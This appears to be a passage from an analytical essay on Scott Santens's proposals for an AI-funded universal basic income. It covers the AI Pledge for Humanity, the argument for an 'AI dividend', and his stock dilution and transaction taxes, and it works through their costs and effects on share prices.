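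Santens and Musk could end up supporting the same policy, and they differ mainly over when to start it. Santens's account of displacement gives him a strong argument for starting early. If workers who lose good jobs keep finding worse ones, unemployment may never rise enough to trigger the payments Musk promises, however much poorer those workers become. Anyone who would wait for mass unemployment needs to explain what happens to these workers in the meantime.

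Santens also questions Musk's motives. He wrote in 2024 that Musk sells machines that replace workers and doesn't want his customers to fear them, and he told the Washington Post in 2026 that universal high income was a marketing tactic. Santens says Gisele Huff's memoir *Force of Nature* documents that Musk told her son Gerald, a Tesla engineer, to stop speaking about UBI or lose his job. None of this shows that Musk doubts his own prediction, since he could both believe it and profit from it. By 2026 Musk was somewhat more specific, writing that the federal government should send out the cheques.

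### The AI Pledge for Humanity

In 2026 Santens launched the AI Pledge for Humanity, which gave AI leaders a way to show that they meant what they said about UBI. He argued that casual predictions of UBI do harm because people watch what the predictors do: "If the architects of AI aren't panicking, why should anyone else?" When a leader forecasts mass job losses but spends nothing to prepare for them, the public concludes that the losses can't be very serious.

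The AI Pledge for Humanity has two tiers. Founding signatories promise part of their income or wealth, and everyone else can sign a petition in support. The pledge commits signatories to invest "meaningfully" from any AI-related earnings, support unconditional cash programmes, promote UBI as a dividend from AI, and back the political effort needed to pay for it. It sets no minimum. Santens suggests 1 per cent of wealth or 5 per cent of income as examples, and accepts that private gifts could never fund a UBI. At $1,000 a month each, Altman's $14 million would support a thousand people for 14 months. The gifts are meant to pay for pilots and campaigning, and the dividend itself would need taxes on wealth or companies.

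Santens described the first tier as "a public, named, specific commitment". In June 2026, the list of founding signatories on the petition page, Action Network's *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, had 108 entries. They include Andrew Yang, the Nobel-winning economist Vernon Smith and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Stating an amount is optional, and only 14 signatories gave a percentage. Yang, Smith and Moskovitz did not. The percentages range from 0.25 per cent of a retired professor's income to 90 per cent of the income of James Norris, who runs two AI safety organisations. Santens promised 5 per cent of his gross income to his own foundation and to Comingle, and at least four others among the 14 named organisations that they had founded or run.

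No head of a leading AI company was on the list. By 22 November 2026, Action Network had counted 1,099 signatures on the petition, too few to put much pressure on companies with hundreds of millions of users.

Santens suggests that people send the pledge to any technology leader who praises UBI, with the message "If you won't sign it, we know what your belief is worth." But a missing signature doesn't prove that a leader is insincere. Altman isn't on the June list, yet Santens credits him with giving real money, along with Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, who gave tens of millions of dollars to pilots and research. A leader might also refuse because the pledge requires support for a permanent UBI now, and he thinks one will be needed only later. The list would be a better test of sincerity if it also recorded how much money each person had given.

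### Shares, taxes and who owns the machines

Since then, AI leaders have mostly made other kinds of offers. In 2026 Altman moved from fixed cash payments towards giving people shared ownership or computing power, an idea that goes back to the American Equity Fund he proposed in 2021. The pledge calls for "permanent, regular, unconditional payments to all". Shared ownership could meet those terms if everyone received a stake that paid out regularly in cash, but computing power could not, because landlords won't accept it as rent and people with no use for it would have to find a buyer.

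In October 2026 Musk promised SpaceX shares for children. The shares may become valuable, but they are neither a regular payment nor universal, and a 45-year-old who has just lost her job would get none. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed taxing AI companies. That comes closer to the pledge's fourth commitment, since Santens wants those who benefit most from AI to contribute most. He also says nobody can credibly support a dividend while lobbying against the taxes to fund it. The tax would fully satisfy him only if the revenue went to everyone as cash. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would count under the pledge to the extent that it pays for unconditional cash or for work towards a UBI.

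Some critics distrust technology leaders' support for UBI, no matter how much those leaders would pay toward it. These critics say that when the people building AI talk about compensating workers, they make job losses sound inevitable, although companies decide what to automate and governments could set limits. A monthly payment also leaves the machines, and decisions about them, with their current owners. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, has a narrower doubt about whether technology billionaires would actually fund the UBI they praise.

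Santens says that Ocasio-Cortez is right to be sceptical. He also partly agrees with the other critics about ownership, since the pledge calls AI's gains "common wealth" and he wants to tax the people who now collect them. But he relies on the income itself to shift power, by letting people refuse bad wages and unsafe conditions. That would help a warehouse worker bargain with her employer, but it would give her no say in what OpenAI builds next unless the payment came with voting shares or some other form of control.

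Santens disagrees with the critics about whether displacement is inevitable. They worry that talk of UBI makes people resign themselves to losing their jobs, while he worries that empty talk of UBI makes people complacent about getting it. Both could happen to someone who hears that AI will take her job and that a cheque will follow, and so does nothing about either. The critics want to contest the automation itself, but Santens has said since 2023 that it should go ahead, which puts him closer to Altman and Musk on that question than to the critics who distrust them.

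## Why he says everyone is owed an AI dividend, and how he would fund it

Santens asks AI leaders to pay for a basic income because he thinks they owe it to the public. In *Universal Basic Income Is Your Productivity Dividend*, a 2026 essay, he argues that the public built AI and should collect a return on it, as shareholders do. He calls this return an AI dividend.

### From a shared inheritance to equal shares

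The argument for a dividend starts with knowledge that predates computers. In *Technological Inheritance and the Case for a Basic Income* (2016), the political economist Gar Alperovitz argued that most income is a gift from the past, because people produce more than their great-grandparents did mainly by starting with knowledge that others worked out. Santens adds that American output per person grew about sevenfold over the twentieth century. The economist Robert Solow attributed nearly 90 per cent of productivity growth in the first half of that century to "technical change", a broad category that includes better education and management.

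Taxpayers also paid for much of the early research. Santens describes DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as the dominant funder of AI research since the 1960s, and notes that the internet grew out of a government network. Billions of people wrote the text and made the recordings that companies used to train their models without asking or paying them. Nobody can work out how much any one person's writing adds to a chatbot's answer. All anyone can say, Santens writes, is that "everyone contributed, and therefore everyone should benefit".

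It doesn't follow that everyone should benefit equally. A novelist with twenty books in the training data contributed more than a newborn baby, even if nobody can measure the difference. The comparison with shareholders doesn't support equal payments either, because companies pay dividends per share, so people with more shares get more. Inherited knowledge is a better basis for equal payments, because the people who invented writing and calculus are dead and nobody alive has a special claim to what they left. The baby and the novelist have the same claim to that inheritance, though the novelist could still ask for separate payment for her books.

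But a supermarket's profits and a surgeon's salary also depend on inherited knowledge, and people already receive some of its value through higher wages and cheaper goods. The argument supports sharing but doesn't establish how much should be shared.

It also gives no reason to limit the dividend to one country. Alperovitz said in a lecture published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics that what any one person, generation "or even nation" adds is tiny compared with what the past has left. Santens writes about billions of contributors but would pay only American citizens and permanent residents. His proposed tax would raise $1.44 trillion a year, enough to pay each of them $365 a month, or everyone in the world about $15 a month. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, notes that Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines have large workforces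 in customer service and data work that AI could automate. Santens's plan would pay nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila, even though she may have helped to train AI and may lose her job to it.

The research funding is the best reason for a national dividend, since American taxpayers paid for DARPA. Each country could also tax its own companies, but that would raise little in Kenya, which has no company like OpenAI. Santens's other two reasons, the inheritance and the training data, therefore support sending part of the money abroad.

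### Where $1,390 a month comes from

Santens bases the size of the dividend on an estimate from the research organisation RAND. In *Measuring the Income Gap from 1975 to 2023*, Price (2025) calculated that the bottom 90 per cent of American workers would have earned $3.9 trillion more in 2023 if incomes had grown more evenly since 1975. Divided among roughly 264 million adults, that comes to $1,231 a month. Santens assumes that the gap has widened since 2023 to about $4.4 trillion, which raises the monthly figure to $1,390. He would pay each adult at least $1,400 a month, just above the $1,330 poverty line for a single adult, and $500 for each child.

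The shortfall affected the bottom 90 per cent, but Santens divides it among everyone, including the top 10 per cent, whose incomes grew faster. He also pays each adult the same, although a worker on $80,000 probably missed out on more than one on $20,000. He wants to include parents who stayed at home, even though they missed no wages at all. So he takes the total from RAND but uses the inheritance argument to divide it, rather than repaying each person's lost wages.

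The figure doesn't measure the gains from AI either. RAND's *A $2.5 Trillion Question* (2020) had already put the gap at $2.5 trillion for 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Santens says AI is speeding up an old trend, but he would have arrived at much the same dividend without chatbots.

Price's estimate also assumes that the economy would have grown just as fast with more equal incomes. Santens describes the $79 trillion total since 1975 as "what was taken", which is too strong for a comparison with a hypothetical economy. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as income. In the 2020 study, RAND counted taxable income and ignored post-tax transfers. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who measure income differently, find much less growth in inequality. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* disputes their conclusion, pointing out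 that the top 1 per cent's share of wealth rose by 7.5 percentage points between 1989 and 2019.

### A tax that companies pay in shares

In June 2026 Santens proposed a stock dilution tax that would raise about a third of the $4.4 trillion. *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?* describes the tax, which would apply to every company whose yearly revenue or value exceeds $100 million. Each year, these companies would issue new shares worth 1.5 per cent of their value to a public fund. A company with 1,000 shares would issue 15 more, so each existing share would represent a slightly smaller part of the company. The fund would sell the new shares evenly over the year's roughly 250 trading days and distribute the proceeds to people in equal monthly payments the following year.

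Santens expects $1.44 trillion a year, or about $365 a month for each adult and child. These figures imply 329 million recipients and companies worth $96 trillion. In a later article for Forward Future, he raised the revenue estimate to $1.76 trillion but left the payment at $365. With 329 million recipients, that revenue would pay about $446 a month, so either the revenue or the payment figure must be wrong.

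The fund would have to sell about $5.8 billion of shares every trading day. Santens compares this to share buybacks in reverse, and notes that American companies bought back about $1.1 trillion of their own stock in 2025 without disrupting the market. The comparison is fair for companies such as Apple, whose shares trade constantly, but the tax also covers private companies. A family-owned wholesaler worth $150 million would have to issue $2.25 million of new shares a year, and the fund would need to find a buyer each trading day for $9,000 of shares that gave no control of the business and were hard to resell.

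He calls the tax inescapable because it dilutes shareholders wherever they live, but they can still move their money out of shares. A company worth $100 billion could borrow $40 billion and pay it out to its owners. Its shares would then be worth about $60 billion, and it would owe $900 million of new shares a year instead of $1.5 billion. The owners could put the cash into bonds or property, which the tax doesn't cover.

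Ordinary savers own shares too, so Santens works out who would lose. He assumes a retirement account with 60 per cent in shares, so a 1.5 per cent tax would slow its growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. The dividend is $4,380 a year, which is 0.9 per cent of about $487,000, so anyone with less than that in their account would gain more from the payments than they lost to the tax. Doubling the tax rate would double both the loss and the payment, so the break-even point would stay the same. He estimates that only about 5 per cent of households have $500,000 or more in retirement accounts.

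The calculation itself is sound. The saver breaks even with $292,000 in shares, which is the average holding per person ($96 trillion divided by 329 million people). So the tax moves money from people who own more stock than average to people who own less, and most people own far less.

### What happens to share prices

Santens also claims that the payment "rises in a straight line with the rate", from $365 at 1.5 per cent to $730 at 3 per cent. That would be true only if the tax did not affect share prices. He expects large fortunes to grow by perhaps 8.5 per cent a year instead of 10, but investors who want 10 per cent will pay less for a share that earns 8.5 per cent.

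A standard formula gives an idea of how much less. A share's price equals its yearly dividend divided by the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. Dilution shrinks each share's slice of the company every year, so the tax rate is added to the bottom of the fraction:

price = dividend ÷ (required return − growth + dilution)

Suppose the required return minus growth is 4 per cent. Without the tax, a share that pays $1 a year costs $1 ÷ 0.04, or $25. With a 1.5 per cent tax, it costs $1 ÷ 0.055, or about $18.18, a fall of 27 per cent. The fund would then collect 1.5 per cent of companies worth about $70 trillion instead of $96 trillion.

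| Tax rate | Santens's monthly payment | Fall in share prices | Monthly payment after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $365 | 27% | $265 |
| 2% | $487 | 33% | $324 |
| 2.5% | $608 | 38% | $374 |
| 3% | $730 | 43% | $417 |

This illustration holds required returns and growth fixed. Prices would fall less if investors accepted lower returns because they had nowhere better to put their money, and further if the tax led companies to invest less. Santens is right, at least in this example, that a higher rate keeps raising more money, but doubling it from 1.5 to 3 per cent raises the payment by only 57 per cent.

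Savers would also lose money up front, because share prices would fall as soon as investors expected the tax to last. Someone with $487,000, including $292,000 in shares, would lose about $80,000. At $265 a month, they would need 25 years of payments to make that up, unless the payments grew. A 75-year-old probably doesn't have time to recover the loss, though a 40-year-old does.

### Selling the shares or keeping them

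Most plans for a public stake in companies involve a fund that keeps its shares and pays out a little each year. Santens calls these funds hoards and wants "a faucet" instead.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most prominent plan in 2026. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of each company. A seven-member commission would vote those shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund's value could give everyone more than $1,000 a year. That is less than a quarter of the $4,380 that Santens promises, though Sanders would tax far fewer companies. Mollenkamp (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican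 control in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

The Sanders fund would also have trouble finding cash for its payments. Under the bill, payments can't require the fund to sell its shares, but Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) points out that such a fund would hold loss-making companies that hadn't yet gone public. Companies without profits rarely pay dividends. Santens would avoid this problem by selling all the shares.

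His main reason for selling the shares is political. He writes that a government that owns shares in companies it regulates is "both shareholder and referee", and that the next administration can use what this one builds for good to reward friends and punish enemies. He cites the Trump administration's stakes in selected companies, including about 10 per cent of Intel. The concern is reasonable, since a fund that kept its 1.5 per cent a year would own about 26 per cent of every large American company after twenty years. But non-voting shares would remove much of the danger and still give the public a stake.

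Santens writes that his tax "makes every American a shareholder", but people would receive cash, and the shares would go to whoever could afford to buy them. Altman's 2021 plan, *Moore's Law for Everything*, is closer to that description. It proposed an American Equity Fund that would each year collect 2.5 per cent of large companies' value in shares and 2.5 per cent of the value of private land in cash. Altman valued the companies at about $50 trillion and the land at $30 trillion. Santens counts the fund among those that hoard assets, but according to the blog semiautomaticwaffle (2025), it would have handed out both shares and money, with about $13,500 a year for each adult within a decade. People could have kept their shares or sold them.

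Santens's second objection to hoards is that a government that issues its own currency doesn't need savings before it can spend. In his account, it creates dollars when it spends and removes them when it taxes. If so, a tax needs to reduce other people's spending enough to make room for the new payments, and wealthy shareholders may hardly cut their spending when their portfolios shrink. The families who receive $365 a month will probably spend most of it. That would help if AI has left shops short of customers, as Santens expects, but it would push up prices if the economy were already at full capacity.

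Santens would add two more payments to raise the monthly total from $365 to more than $1,200. One is a refundable tax credit of $375 a month, which would replace the standard deduction, the amount of income on which Americans pay no income tax. Someone too poor to pay income tax would gain the full $375. A single person taxed at 22 per cent would gain only about $107, because the deduction was already worth about $268 a month to them in 2024.

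The other would pay $485 a month from a tax of about 0.12 per cent on each side of every electronic payment. He puts total payments at more than $1.5 quadrillion a year, most of it finance, and expects that total to grow as AI programs buy services from one another. The tax would cost half a cent on a $5 coffee, but much of finance works on margins thinner than 0.12 per cent. A bank that lends money overnight at 4 per cent a year earns about 0.011 per cent, and it would pay the tax both when the money left and when it came back, so much of that lending would stop. By Santens's figures, the tax could lose some revenue and still fund the payment, because it would raise $3.6 trillion if nobody changed their behaviour and the payment needs only about $1.9 trillion.

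### Fourteen trillion dollars or 2 per cent of output

The journalist Eduardo Porter thinks a universal basic income is too expensive. In *Why Universal Basic Income Still Can't Meet the Challenges*, Porter (2025) calculated that giving every adult the median American wage, about $53,000 a year, would cost more than $14 trillion, or 45 per cent of the country's output. Since the 1960s, American governments have never collected even 30 per cent of output in taxes. Santens replied that nobody was proposing such a payment. He cited Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach, who put the net cost of paying $16,000 to each adult and $8,000 to each child at $605 billion to $649 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of output.

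Gross cost is the sum of all payments, and net cost excludes the part of each payment that its recipient returns through the taxes that fund the payments. Suppose a country has two people, Ann, who earns $10,000, and Ben, who earns $90,000. Each receives $16,000, so the gross cost is $32,000. A 32 per cent tax on their earnings covers it, with Ann paying $3,200 and Ben $28,800. Ann is then $12,800 better off and Ben $12,800 worse off, so the net cost is the $12,800 that moves from Ben to Ann.

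The two sides' cost estimates therefore measure different things. Porter's payment is more than three times as large for each adult, and he counts the gross cost. The plan Santens cites has a gross cost of nearly $5 trillion. Net cost is the better measure of how much money changes hands, but gross cost still matters because it largely determines tax rates. Ann, for example, gains overall but keeps only 68 cents of each extra dollar she earns.

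Widerquist and Rossbach get their low figure by assuming that people pay back 50 cents of every dollar they earn until they have returned the whole payment, which for a single adult happens at $32,000. With payroll tax and a 12 per cent income tax added, some families would keep only about 30 cents of each extra dollar. An earlier calculation, in the World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017), used a 40 per cent tax and put the net cost at about $900 billion, even though the payments were smaller. A more detailed estimate based on household records puts the cost of the $16,000 plan at $784 billion, or 2.7 per cent of output, still far below Porter's figure.

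However, Santens can't apply this 2 per cent figure to a payment funded by his own tax. The figure is low because most people pay back most of what they receive. The stock dilution tax appeals because it takes little from most people, so the net cost would be much closer to the full $1.44 trillion, or between 4 and 5 per cent of output, even though the payment would be only about a quarter the size.

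Porter also argues that UBI fails whether or not AI ends work, an argument Santens calls "heads-I-win-tails-you-lose". If AI ends work, Porter says, the wages that governments tax will disappear, and he finds it "a bit ridiculous" to support people by taxing what they buy. If work survives, he says, the problem is low pay, which a wage subsidy can fix for much less.

Porter partly concedes the point on funding. He writes that machines that need no workers could produce so much that "it might be easy to raise the money", and he suggests taxing land, pollution and the owners of the robots. Santens's taxes on shares and payments would also still raise money if wages disappeared. Porter worries more about who would hold power in that world, because the owners of the machines would probably decide how much everyone else got. He suggests that people might need a share in the machines themselves.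 Santens has no good answer to this, since his fund sells every share it receives, and the dividend payments would last only as long as Congress kept making the owners pay.

Santens expects work to survive, but with many people pushed into worse jobs. Porter's wage subsidy does best in that case, because it would top up Jim's lower pay without sending money to everyone else. But it would not help Jim while he was out of work, or someone caring for a parent full-time. Santens also objects that a subsidy makes people more dependent on having a job. He expects a UBI to push pay up instead, though the study Altman backed found no such gain among the people it paid.
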